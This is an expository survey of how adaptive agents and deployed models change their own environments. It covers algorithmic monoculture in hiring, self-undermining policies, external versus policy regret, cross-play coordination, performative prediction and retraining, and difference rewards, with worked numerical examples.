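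The limit is 2 because an equilibrium achieves at least half of the best total. In an equilibrium, firms that choose earlier may take some of the people whom later firms would hire in the best arrangement. If those people account for at least half of the best total, the equilibrium includes their value and so reaches half. Otherwise, more than half of the best total is still available when the firms' turns come, and each firm could pursue its share by switching to the ranking it uses in the best arrangement. Since no firm gains by switching in an equilibrium, the firms must already be getting at least that much in total.

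The limit cannot be lower in general. Suppose a huge pool of candidates contains only two valuable ones, one worth slightly more than the other. One shared ranking always puts the best candidate first and orders everyone else at random. Another always places both valuable candidates near enough to the top that the firms would hire both if they all used it. Each firm still prefers the ranking with the best candidate first, because it might be the first to choose. When all firms use that ranking, they almost certainly miss the other valuable candidate. As the number of firms grows, the ratio approaches 2.

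Firms can therefore lose at most half of what they would have earned without the shared algorithm, provided their old rankings are still available. A loss of nearly half would still be serious, and the bound does not make the fixed test more reliable. In the three-candidate example, the test showed a gain but adoption led to a loss, even though the ratio was close to 1.

The proof requires that no hire has negative value. Kleinberg and Raghavan allow a worker to cost more in wages than he produces, and in that case they can construct examples where a positive total becomes negative. The rankings must also be "stochastically consistent", which means roughly that for any two candidates, the right order is at least as likely as the wrong one, wherever the others stand. Common error models satisfy this, but a ranking with a systematic bias against some group may not. If the right order is only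 guaranteed to be (1 − δ) times as likely as the wrong one, the bound becomes

$$1 + \frac{1}{(1-\delta)^2}$$

This is about 2.2 when δ is 0.1 and 5 when δ is 0.5. Without restrictions on the rankings, the loss ratio can grow in proportion to the number of firms. Welfare here means the total value of hires to firms, so the bound does not limit the harm to an applicant whom every firm rejects because of the same error. Kleinberg and colleagues leave open the price of anarchy in Jagadeesan and colleagues' model.

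*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) supports the view that monoculture does modest damage to welfare if firms can choose rationally whether to adopt. It contrasts this with a model by Peng and Garg in which monoculture can be arbitrarily worse than separate judgement. It also reports simulations of a job market in which firms either made separate estimates of each candidate, shared one estimate, or shared the average of all the separate estimates. Sharing the average worked best, with separate estimates close behind and a single shared estimate further back. On this evidence, the harm comes from losing independent information, and firms can share an algorithm without that loss if it combines their separate judgements.

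These hiring and prediction models hold prices fixed, but in many markets a popular choice becomes more expensive or runs out. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) studies a freight market in which language models choose for shippers, and prices, capacities and ratings respond to their choices. On the first day, the models agreed as strongly as fixed-environment studies would predict, but whether the agreement lasted depended on the market's institutions. Adopters could also abandon a crowded choice on their own. The paper cites experiments by Ballestero and colleagues in which human players learned to choose differently from one another when the payoffs rewarded it, while language models kept making similar choices.

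## The learning argument: adapting agents change each other's environment

In the hiring models, each firm chooses a ranking once and keeps it. The learning argument applies when agents keep revising their policies as they gain experience. Tuning a policy more closely to other agents' past behaviour can then make its results worse.

### From a decision problem to a game

Researchers usually model a single learner's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the learner is in some state s and chooses an action a. A fixed rule P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each possible next state s′, and another fixed rule R(s, a) gives the reward. The value J(π) of a policy π is the total that the learner can expect to collect by following it:

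$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s_0, a_0) + \gamma R(s_1, a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2, a_2) + \cdots\right]$$

E is an average over chance, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Because P and R do not depend on the policy, some policy is at least as good as all the others. If there are finitely many states and actions, a learner that tries every action often enough in every state can find such a policy. Data collected under one policy can also help evaluate another.

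A Markov game has several agents, and the next state and the rewards depend on what all of them do. Suppose there are two agents and the second one's action is b. If the second agent follows a fixed policy π<sub>2</sub>, the first still faces a Markov decision process, with the dynamics

$$\tilde{P}(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \pi_2(b \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a, b)$$

The success rate an agent learns for an action is an average over what the other agents do. For example, a warehouse robot can get through a narrow aisle unless another robot enters from the far end. If another robot does so 20 per cent of the time, the first robot gets through 80 per cent of the time and can learn this rate from experience. But if the other robots are learning too, they may start to avoid the aisle or crowd into it. The 80 per cent figure is then out of date, even though the aisle and the robots' motors are the same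 as before.

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) explains that when agents each learn as if they were alone, the environment becomes non-stationary, because its probabilities change as the others learn. It also stops being Markovian, because what happens next depends on what the other agents have learned so far as well as on the current state. Many learning algorithms then lose their guarantee of convergence. Each agent also no longer has a single best policy to converge to, since its best choice depends on what the others do.

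An algorithm without a guarantee may still work. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) cites strong results for independent learners in a team combat benchmark based on the video game StarCraft.

### Policies that undermine themselves

Trivedi and colleagues argue that most AI development treats the world as a decision process with fixed dynamics. Developers train a model on a fixed body of text, refine it against a frozen reward model, and score it on tests that do not change in response. After release, people, institutions and other programs adapt, so the dynamics P become P<sub>π</sub>, which depend on the deployed policy π. This change is called endogenous non-stationarity, and it can affect the rewards too.

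They define the train-test-deploy gap as

$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = J_{\text{train}}(\pi) - J_{\text{deploy}}(\pi)$$

where J<sub>train</sub> is the policy's value under the historical dynamics and J<sub>deploy</sub> is its value under P<sub>π</sub>. A gap need not mislead a designer who is choosing between policies. If every policy did ten points worse in deployment than in training, the best one in training would still be the best in deployment.

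Their self-undermining property is a stronger condition. With θ again standing for the policy's settings, the property holds at θ if

$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{train}} \cdot \nabla_\theta J_{\text{deploy}} < 0$$

This means that the small adjustment that most improves the score on historical data makes the result in deployment worse.

For example, PageRank, an early search engine method, ranked a web page by the links pointing to it, which worked well while people linked mainly to pages they found useful. Trivedi and colleagues cite research on how spammers exploited the method and then adapted to each countermeasure. Suppose that giving links more weight would raise the quality of results by 2 points if the links stayed the same, and that each percentage point increase in fake links lowers quality by half a point. If the change leads spammers to increase the share of fake links by 1 percentage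 point, quality still rises by 1.5 points, but if they increase it by 6, quality falls by 1 point, even though a test on last year's links would have shown an improvement.

Their formal result gives conditions under which a policy undermines itself:

- The other agents best-respond to the deployed policy.
- Their best responses change smoothly as its settings change.
- The policy exploits regularities that last only while the others stay fixed, so a change that improves training performance would also improve deployment performance if nobody reacted.
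- The others' adaptation lowers the policy's performance in deployment.
- The reaction to a small change in settings is large enough.

The proof uses the earlier formula for the direct effect and the effect through others. The third condition makes the direct effect positive, and the fourth is meant to make the effect through others negative. If the reaction is large enough, the negative effect outweighs the positive one. The conclusion therefore depends mainly on the last two conditions. Smoothness only ensures that the derivatives exist, and any harmful reaction that is large enough would give the same result, whether or not it was a best response.

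Neither of these two conditions holds everywhere. When the petrol station owner raised her price, her rival's reaction increased her profit. A large reaction is not enough, because it must also go in the harmful direction, as the proof sketch assumes. The size of reactions has to be measured.

Trivedi and colleagues expect the problem to grow with capability, because a system that exploits patterns more deeply gives others more reason to adapt. This is plausible for spam, but it does not follow from the formal result, which contains no measure of capability. Some of their evidence also fits the definition poorly. They cite studies in which habitual users of satellite navigation formed weaker mental maps and writers with a spell-checker paid less attention to spelling. These tools changed their users but did not necessarily perform worse as a result. A spell-checker may even become more useful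 to people who have stopped checking their own spelling.

They also conclude from this argument that developers should test systems against co-players that adapt, and that deploying a system can tip a whole group of agents into a worse equilibrium.

### Is adaptation only a harder prediction problem?

Trivedi and colleagues consider the objection that a sufficiently capable system could learn to predict other agents' reactions and plan for them. AI systems have already solved problems that people once thought intractable, such as image recognition and protein folding. On this view, replacing P with P<sub>π</sub> adds variables to the problem but does not change its nature.

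They reply that a new system creates situations for which no past data exist. People also react to predictions, which can make the predictions wrong. When traders find a predictable pattern in prices, they trade on it until it disappears, and an alarming epidemic forecast may keep people at home and so prevent the epidemic. There are also too many people, institutions and programs to model together. If each agent models the others' models of it, the chain has no natural end. A designer has to stop somewhere and treat the last agent as fixed, which repeats the original mistake.

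A forecast can be right even when people react to it. Suppose a road takes 60 − f/2 minutes when the radio forecasts f minutes, because a worse forecast keeps more drivers away. If the radio forecasts 60 minutes, the journey takes 30, but if it forecasts 40, the journey takes 40. To find the accurate forecast, the forecaster must know how drivers react. The lack of data on reactions is therefore a more serious difficulty than the reactions themselves, at least for the first system of its kind. Later designers can study how people reacted to earlier systems.

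Trivedi and colleagues also argue that open societies would not accept a system that used its predictions to steer everyone, however accurate they were, because people disagree about aims and are entitled to challenge decisions that affect them. This objection limits how a designer may use predictions but doesn't affect whether prediction is possible.

### External regret and policy regret

The theory of regret makes the dispute more precise, because it identifies kinds of opponent that a learner can and cannot learn to handle. Regret is the difference between what a learner earned and what it could have earned by some alternative. Let r<sub>t</sub>(a<sub>1</sub>, …, a<sub>t</sub>) be its payoff in round t, which may depend on all its actions so far because the opponent may have reacted to them. Over T rounds, external regret is

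$$\max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_1, \ldots, a_t)$$

It compares the learner's total with what the best single action would have earned against the moves the opponent actually made. This is in effect a fixed-co-player test, because it holds the opponent's recorded moves fixed.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, objected that this comparison describes an impossible situation, in which the opponent reacts to one sequence of actions while the learner secretly plays another. They proposed policy regret instead:

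$$\max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a, \ldots, a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_1, \ldots, a_t)$$

Here the learner plays the alternative action from the start, and the opponent reacts to it. If the opponent ignores the learner, the two measures are equal.

They can differ greatly in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the learner's previous move. The table compares two learners over 100 rounds.

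| | Always defects | Always cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Total payoff | 104 | 300 |
| Best single action against the recorded moves | 104 (defect) | 500 (defect) |
| External regret | 0 | 200 |
| Best single action when tit-for-tat reacts | 300 (cooperate) | 300 (cooperate) |
| Policy regret | 196 | 0 |

The defector earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the 99 later rounds, when its opponent also defects. Defection was the best response to the opponent's recorded moves, so the defector's external regret is zero. The cooperator earns 3 a round against an opponent that always cooperates. Defecting against those recorded moves would have earned 5 a round, so the cooperator's external regret is 2 a round. A designer who chose the agent with lower external regret would pick the defector, which earns about a third as much as the cooperator.

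The same problem arises when both players learn. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) notes that if both players in this game reduce their external regret per round to zero, their average play converges to mutual defection. Two tit-for-tat players would cooperate throughout and earn three times as much, but each would have high external regret.

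### When the two measures conflict

A learner has "no regret" if its average regret per round shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proved that a learner with no policy regret can still have external regret, even though policy regret takes more into account. In some environments, every sequence of actions that does well by one measure does badly by the other.

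This example adapts their construction. A café's customers come only if it charged its normal price on each of the previous two days. When they come, the café earns ½ that day at the normal price or 1 at a high price. Otherwise it earns nothing. Always charging the normal price earns ½ a day, the highest average possible. But external regret treats the customers' arrivals as fixed. Since they came every day, a high price would by this measure have earned 1 a day, so the café's external regret is ½ a day.

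To have no external regret, the café must charge the high price on almost every day when customers come. After each high price, customers stay away for at least two days, so the café earns at most ⅓ a day on average. That is ⅙ less than it would earn by always charging the normal price.

The 2018 paper also shows that the conflict disappears if both players use learning algorithms that have no external regret and are stable, meaning that a change in the opponent's last few moves would barely alter what the algorithm does next. Several standard algorithms qualify. Such an opponent is almost fixed in the short run, so its recorded moves are a good guide to what it would have done if the other player's last few moves had been different.

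Liu and colleagues object that this condition excludes much of the adaptation that policy regret was meant to capture. Tit-for-tat violates the condition because its next move depends entirely on the learner's last move.

### Which opponents a learner can handle

No learner can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent. The 2012 paper proves this with an opponent that always remembers the learner's first action. If that action is a particular one, the opponent makes every later round as bad as possible, whatever the learner does. A learner that does not know which action to avoid may start with it, and can never recover. If the opponent remembers only a limited number of rounds, the learner can achieve low policy regret by repeating each action for more rounds than the opponent remembers.

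*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) extends the analysis to Markov games, where the learner chooses a policy for each episode. Its results depend on how the opponent reacts.

| Opponent | Worst case for the learner |
|---|---|
| Remembers every past policy | Average regret never shrinks to zero |
| Has limited memory, but changes its way of reacting arbitrarily | Needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with their length |
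| Has limited memory and a fixed way of reacting | May need about as many episodes as it has policies to choose from |
| Also reacts similarly to similar policies | Total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes |

The second result holds even if the opponent ignores the learner, so drift alone can make learning impractical. The third can be just as discouraging, because 10 states, 2 actions and episodes of 5 steps already allow 2<sup>50</sup> deterministic policies, or about 10<sup>15</sup>. In the last case, a hundred times as many episodes bring only about ten times as much total regret, so average regret per episode falls to about a tenth.

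Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, obtained the same square-root growth in regret for games in which the players see only part of the state, provided that the opponent has limited memory and reacts smoothly to changes in the learner's policy. Arora also proved that no algorithm can achieve slower growth, even against an opponent that never adapts. Smooth adaptation with limited memory therefore does not worsen the growth rate, although it can increase the regret by a constant factor.

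Earlier definitions of regret compare the learner with a fixed action or policy. Liu and colleagues proposed a more demanding comparison, in which the alternative strategy can change over time and react to the history of play, as tit-for-tat does. They proved that a learner can have no regret by this measure only if the alternative changes slowly and both it and the opponents have imperfect memory. Limiting memory to one round is not enough, because a player can encode earlier moves in its latest one. They therefore assume that the influence of past events fades exponentially. In their experiments, learners that minimised the new measure cooperated more and earned higher rewards in games such as the Stag Hunt, where two players do best by hunting together but each can play safe alone.

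These theorems partly support the view that adaptation is a prediction problem, since a learner can master opponents that forget and that react in regular ways. But it learns by playing against them many times, so a designer with only records from before deployment cannot rely on these guarantees.

### Partners from another training run

In 2017, Lanctot and colleagues measured how much agents that learn together come to depend on each other. They trained pairs of agents in simple grid-based games, including laser tag, where an agent scores a point by hitting the other twice with its beam. They repeated the training, changing only the random seed (the number that starts a program's random choices). Then they paired agents from different runs and compared each pair's total reward with that of agents trained together.

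On a small laser tag map, agents' average reward fell 34 per cent, from 30.4 with their original partner to 20.0 with a partner from another run. On a larger map, where each agent saw less of the arena, it fell 72 per cent. In two other games, where agents collected apples or travelled to a destination, it fell by about 2 per cent or less, presumably because the agents had little need to coordinate.

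Training agents against a mixture of policies at several skill levels reduced the losses. On the small map, reward with the original partner fell slightly, to 28.2, but reward with a partner from another run rose to 26.6. On the larger map, the loss fell from 72 to 15 per cent.

Every policy was frozen during the comparison, so the partners were unfamiliar but did not learn. The experiment is therefore not evidence that agents undermine themselves by provoking others to adapt. A test with fixed co-players can also detect dependence on familiar partners if it includes enough different partners.

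Later researchers studied this problem as zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating with a new partner without further training. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes several methods that train an agent with a varied set of partners. One of them, Fictitious Co-Play, uses partners from different runs, saved at the start, middle and end of their training, so that the agent meets both beginners and experts. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies the environment as well. It reports that agents trained only with copies of themselves still often fail to coordinate with new partners in cooperative tasks.

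This failure does not always occur. In *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, agents trained by a standard independent method did as well with new teammates as agents trained with rotating partners. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) found that simulated drivers from five separate training runs performed about as well with each other as with copies of themselves.

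Partners built by different teams could differ in more than their random seeds. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested this with Other-Play, a training method that discourages agents from settling on arbitrary conventions. They wrote 22 versions of the program, discarded the 11 that played poorly even with their own partners, and paired agents from the rest. Pairs from different versions scored 4.85 on average and pairs from different runs of the same version scored 4.89, a difference well within the margin of error. They tested only one training method in one cooperative game, and a single team wrote all the versions.

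## The case for retraining: performative prediction

Many organisations deal with a changing environment by refitting their models to recent data, as the forecasters whom Lucas criticised did every quarter. Supporters of retraining argue that a model often changes the data only by a limited amount, so a developer who keeps refitting can catch up. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) works out when this is true. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge her a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

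### Risk before and after deployment

Most theory of machine learning assumes that all examples come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a distribution map D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that results from deploying the model with settings θ. Each example z usually consists of some facts about a person and an outcome, and the loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on that example. The performative risk is a model's average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

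$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\, \ell(z; \theta)$$

A fixed-co-player test instead measures a candidate θ′ on data that the current model θ produced. Perdomo and colleagues call this the decoupled performative risk:

$$DPR(\theta, \theta') = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\, \ell(z; \theta')$$

The co-players here are the people in the data, and the map D describes their combined response. D never changes, so the framework leaves out drift.

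A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk. It is performatively stable if, on the data it produces, no other model has a lower loss. A developer who retrains on the data a stable model produces gets the same model back.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, which can stand for a loan. Suppose a bank lends to two equally large groups, X = 1 and X = −1. Its model predicts that a borrower will repay with probability ½ + θX, while the true probability is ½ + (μ + εθ)X, with μ and ε both equal to 0.2. If the bank predicts 50 per cent for everybody (θ = 0), 70 per cent of the first group repay and 30 per cent of the second. If it predicts a higher rate for the first group (θ > 0), those borrowers get cheaper loans and repay more often, while the others pay more and default more often. The loss is the squared difference between the prediction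 and the outcome, which is 1 for repayment and 0 for default.

The model that best fits the original data has θ = 0.20 and predicts 70 and 30 per cent. Once the bank uses it, the repayment rates become 74 and 26 per cent, so refitting gives θ = 0.24. The next round gives 0.248, and further rounds approach μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. The model with θ = 0.25 is stable because borrowers repay at the rates it predicts, 75 and 25 per cent. The optimal model, however, has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.33.

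| Model | θ | Loss on the original data | Loss after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit to the original data | 0.20 | 0.210 | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 0.213 | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 0.228 | 0.183 |

The fixed test ranks the three models in exactly the wrong order. The optimal model predicts that 83 per cent of the favoured group will repay, although only 77 per cent do. This exaggeration makes the prediction somewhat less accurate, but it also pushes repayment rates further from 50 per cent, which makes individual outcomes easier to predict.

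### A bound on the fixed test's error

Perdomo and colleagues limit the response with a condition called sensitivity. A distribution map is ε-sensitive if, for any two models,

$$W_1(D(\theta), D(\theta')) \le \varepsilon \, \lVert \theta - \theta' \rVert$$

The right side multiplies ε by the distance between the models' settings. W<sub>1</sub> is the earth mover's distance between the two distributions. If each distribution is a pile of earth, W<sub>1</sub> is the smallest average distance the earth must travel to turn one pile into the other. In the bank example, raising θ by 0.1 changes the outcomes of 2 per cent of borrowers, so the sensitivity ε is 0.2.

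Suppose also that the loss is L-Lipschitz in the data, which means that moving an example by some distance changes its loss by at most L times that distance. Moving all the data by an average distance of W<sub>1</sub> then changes the average loss by at most L·W<sub>1</sub>. The performative risk of θ′ and its result in the fixed test differ only in the data, so

$$|PR(\theta') - DPR(\theta, \theta')| \le L \cdot W_1(D(\theta), D(\theta')) \le L\,\varepsilon\,\lVert \theta' - \theta \rVert$$

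Developers can trust a fixed test when a candidate beats the current model on it by more than Lε‖θ′ − θ‖. The test measures the current model correctly, because the data was collected while that model was deployed, and a candidate that wins by this margin will still be better after deployment.

In the bank example, changing one outcome changes the loss by 2θ′. For a move from θ = 0 to 0.20, the error is at most 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.016. The test shows the loss falling by 0.040, from 0.250 to 0.210, so the bank can rely on the new model being better. For a move to 0.33, the error could be as large as 0.044, but the measured improvement is only 0.022. The bank therefore cannot tell from the test whether this model is better than the current one, although it would be the best of all.

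Small steps are safer, since halving the step halves the possible error. But a developer can only use the rule if they know roughly how large ε is. Data from a single deployed model contain no information about ε, so the developer has to vary the model and see how people react.

### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues model retraining as a sequence in which each model minimises the loss on the data that the previous one produced:

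$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta'} DPR(\theta_t, \theta')$$

They proved that the sequence converges to a single stable model, wherever it starts, if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

The constant γ is the minimum curvature of the loss with respect to the model's settings. When γ is large, the loss rises steeply on either side of the best settings. The constant β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change with the data or the settings.

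The condition comes from comparing two models whose settings are a distance d apart. Their data differ by at most εd, so the slopes of their average losses differ by at most βεd. Refitting each model to its data moves its settings to where the slope is zero. Since the slope changes by at least γ per unit of distance, the two refitted models are at most (εβ/γ)d apart. If εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining multiplies the model's distance from the stable one by at most εβ/γ.

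In the bank example, where only outcomes change, β and γ are both 2 and the factor is 0.2. The distance to the stable model falls from 0.05 to 0.01 and then to 0.002. Convergence can be slow when the factor is close to 1. With a factor of 0.99, halving the distance may take 69 rounds.

A stable model is also close to an optimal one if the response is weak. Let d now be the distance between them. On the stable model's data, the optimal model's loss is higher by at least (γ/2)d², because of the curvature. After deployment, the optimal model's loss is no higher than the stable model's, so it must fall by at least that amount when the data change. By the bound on the fixed test's error, it can fall by at most Lεd. It follows that

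$$\lVert \theta_{PO} - \theta_{PS} \rVert \le \frac{2L\varepsilon}{\gamma}$$

where PO stands for performatively optimal and PS for performatively stable. For the bank, L is 0.67 at the optimal model, so the distance is at most 0.13. The actual distance is 0.08.

These results make a strong case for retraining when people react weakly and smoothly. The developer doesn't need a theory of why people react, and a few rounds of retraining may be enough to get near the best possible model.

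But Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. Suppose all drivers avoid a road when the forecast chance of a jam is 50 per cent or more. Below 50 per cent, they all take it and cause a jam. A forecaster who refits to the previous day's traffic will alternate between 0 and 100 per cent. No stable forecast exists, because a tiny change in the forecast can change every driver's choice. The optimal forecast is 50 per cent, which is still off by 50 percentage points because every driver then avoids the road and no jam occurs.

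Thresholds like this are common. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) mentions public schools that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. It cites evidence from Wisconsin that the actual chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff, a response that no finite ε can describe.

### Several learners

*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner et al., 2022) extended the framework to several learners whose models jointly shape the data. For example, travel times depend on the forecasts of every navigation app that drivers use. In a performatively stable equilibrium, each learner's model is the best one for the data that the current models jointly produce. In a Nash equilibrium, each learner also takes into account how changing its own model would change the data.

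Suppose two banks split the influence that one bank had, so that each moves repayment by 0.1 per unit of θ. If both keep retraining, they settle at θ = 0.25, as the single bank did. In the Nash equilibrium, each chooses about 0.29, because it accounts for its own influence on borrowers. The best choice for the two together is still 0.33. Neither bank goes that far on its own, because its rival gets part of the benefit, as the rival's borrowers also become easier to predict.

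When each learner's loss depends only on its own model and the data, joint retraining converges if

$$\sqrt{\sum_i \left(\frac{\varepsilon_i \beta_i}{\gamma_i}\right)^2} < 1$$

where ε<sub>i</sub> is the sensitivity of learner i's data to changes in all the models. The left side equals 0.2 for the two banks. If every bank instead had as much influence as the single bank did, it would be 0.2 times the number of banks, and the guarantee would end at five. As Farina and Perdomo point out, the condition becomes harder to meet as learners are added. Without it, joint retraining may never settle and can even become chaotic.

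Narang and colleagues left open how good these equilibria are compared with the best outcome for everyone.

### Stability without limits on the response

Farina and Perdomo removed the restrictions on how people react by letting the developer choose among models at random. The developer runs any no-regret learning algorithm for T rounds and deploys a new model in each. Afterwards, the developer picks one of the T models at random for each new prediction. This mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces.

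They proved that the mixture is stable up to an error equal to the algorithm's average external regret per round, which shrinks to zero as T grows. Like external regret, stability is measured against the best single model, but it uses the average data from each model instead of one particular sample. The differences between the samples and the averages cancel out in expectation for any distribution map.

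In the traffic example, a forecaster could predict the average of all past days instead of repeating yesterday's value. After an initial forecast of 0, the next ones would be 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖ and so on, approaching the optimal forecast of ½. The theorem also covers any number of learners, however strongly they affect the data, if each uses a no-regret algorithm.

The drawback of this generality is that stability may be of little value. It doesn't account for the data that another model would have produced, just as external regret didn't account for how tit-for-tat would have responded to cooperation.

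The method may also need many deployments. A social media company might collect plenty of data every day but replace its model only a few dozen times a year. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) therefore presents an algorithm that repeatedly cuts the space of possible models in two. It finds a stable mixture after roughly d·log(1/δ) deployments, where d is the number of settings in the model and δ is the error the developer will tolerate. With 10 settings and an error of 0.01, that is about 46 deployments, ignoring constants and smaller factors. A no-regret algorithm whose average regret shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds would need about 10,000.

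They also proved that, when δ is small, no method can do much better in the worst case. The guarantee still requires millions of deployments for a model with a million settings, so it is practical only for small models.

If εβ/γ is at most 1, the developer can average the settings of the models in this mixture to get a single stable model. Above 1, finding a stable model can be very hard even when one exists. Farina and Perdomo cite a proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that the problem is PPAD-hard. This means it is at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium in general, for which no efficient method is known.

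### When the stable model is the worst one

Retraining can converge as the theorem predicts and still produce the worst possible result. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proves this with a simple loss function, which can describe a theatre choosing the size of its season, θ, from 0 (no programme) to 1 (a full programme). The theatre's profit is θz − θ²/2, where z is the public's interest. Interest grows with the size of the programme, with z = 0.75θ.

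A full season earns a profit of 0.25. The manager measures the public's interest at 0.75 and treats it as fixed. On that assumption, the best plan is to cut the season to 0.75, which should raise profit to 0.28. But after the cut, interest falls to 0.56 and profit to 0.14. The manager measures interest again and cuts the season to 0.56, and so on until the theatre closes.

Each cut looks like an improvement in a fixed test but makes the theatre worse off. The conditions for convergence all hold, with β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75. The stable size is zero, which gives the lowest profit of any size. The bound on the distance between stable and optimal models is 1.5, which rules out nothing because sizes only range from 0 to 1.

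Miller and colleagues showed that retraining can lead to the worst model in this way when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β. When ε is below γ/(2β) and the distribution map meets a further condition, the performative risk is convex, so a developer can search for the optimal model directly without getting stuck at one that is only locally best. For some kinds of response, the risk is convex however strong the response is.

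To make the search faster, Miller and colleagues propose that the developer first estimate how the data respond to different models and then choose the model with the lowest predicted loss. This is similar to Lucas's remedy, except that the developer estimates how the data as a whole change rather than people's preferences. The proposal gives up the main advantage of retraining, which is that nobody has to predict the response.

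### Predicting social events

Long before machine learning, economists asked whether a forecast can be right when people react to it. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces the question to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing them can make them false. In 1954, Herbert Simon replied that an accurate public forecast can exist, as did Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani. They used fixed-point theorems, which give conditions under which a function has an input equal to its output.

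In the earlier road example, journey time fell as the radio's forecast rose, and a forecast of 40 minutes came true. More generally, if the result varies smoothly with the forecast and both lie between 0 and 100, as vote shares do, some forecast always matches the result it produces.

These proofs did not give an efficient way to find the forecast. Perdomo showed that a forecaster can always find it efficiently from experience, even if people's reactions jump suddenly as the forecast changes. In one method, the forecaster weights past errors by how similar those cases are to the new one, and picks a value at which the weighted errors cancel out. The forecaster then chooses at random among the rules from different rounds. The resulting forecasts are right on average, both overall and within many groups of people and ranges of forecasts. The remaining error shrinks with the square root of the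 amount of data, so a hundred times as much data cuts it to a tenth. The proof assumes that outcomes stay within a fixed range and that forecasts affect only the outcomes, not the facts the forecaster relies on.

Perdomo then argues that such accuracy is often undesirable. In his example, an event happens with probability p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 0.5, and with probability p − 0.01 if it is higher. Suppose the event is the failure of a bank whose depositors read the forecasts. No single forecast matches the resulting probability of failure. A forecaster can still be right on average by alternating at random between 0.5 and a number just above it, and the bank then fails half the time. These forecasts are accurate by the standard of Simon and of Grunberg and Modigliani, but their average squared error is about 0.25, as high as that of the worst fixed forecast. A forecast of 0 would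 have an error of only 0.01, because the bank would then fail 1 per cent of the time.

A forecast of 1 also has an error of 0.01, since the bank would then fail 99 per cent of the time. The two forecasts have the same prediction loss, even though the bank is likely to survive only under the other forecast. Prediction loss is therefore itself a proxy objective, and even a performatively optimal model may do badly on the true objective. In the earlier lending example, the optimal model reduced its loss partly by making the disfavoured group default more often, and it widened the gap in repayment between the groups from 40 to 53 percentage points.

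Perdomo notes that the loss does not have to measure accuracy. A designer could instead score the outcome, such as whether the bank survives, and the forecast of 0 would then be clearly better. But a forecaster with that goal has a reason to publish whatever keeps depositors calm, even if it is false.

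## The case for changing the objective: incentives that stay aligned as others move

Other researchers would replace the proxy objective rather than keep it and retrain on new data. Better forecasts would not help the drivers in Braess's network, who already know how long every route takes. Each driver's objective is her own journey time, which leaves out the delay she causes others. If her score included that delay, she would gain from taking the shortcut only when doing so reduced the total travel time, however many others were using it.

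### Difference rewards

Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, applied this idea to routers, which pass packets of data through a network. They scored each agent by total welfare minus what it would be without that agent's contribution. They called this the "wonderful life utility", but it is now usually called the difference reward.

Let G be total welfare, a<sub>i</sub> the action of agent i, a<sub>−i</sub> the actions of all the others, and ∅ the absence of any action. The score is

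$$D_i(a_i, a_{-i}) = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - G(\varnothing, a_{-i})$$

If agent i switches to another action b<sub>i</sub> while the others stay as they are, its score changes by

$$D_i(b_i, a_{-i}) - D_i(a_i, a_{-i}) = G(b_i, a_{-i}) - G(a_i, a_{-i})$$

The term G(∅, a<sub>−i</sub>) cancels because it does not depend on what agent i does. Any gain in the agent's score is therefore an equal gain in total welfare, whatever the others are doing.

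In Braess's network, G is minus the total travel time of all 4,000 drivers. The table shows the effect, in minutes, of one more driver moving from an old route to the shortcut.

| Drivers already on the shortcut | Change in her own time | Change in the others' total time | Change in her score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −25 | +20 | +5 |
| 500 | −22.5 | +22.5 | 0 |
| 2,500 | −12.5 | +32.5 | −20 |
| 3,999 | −5 | +40 | −35 |

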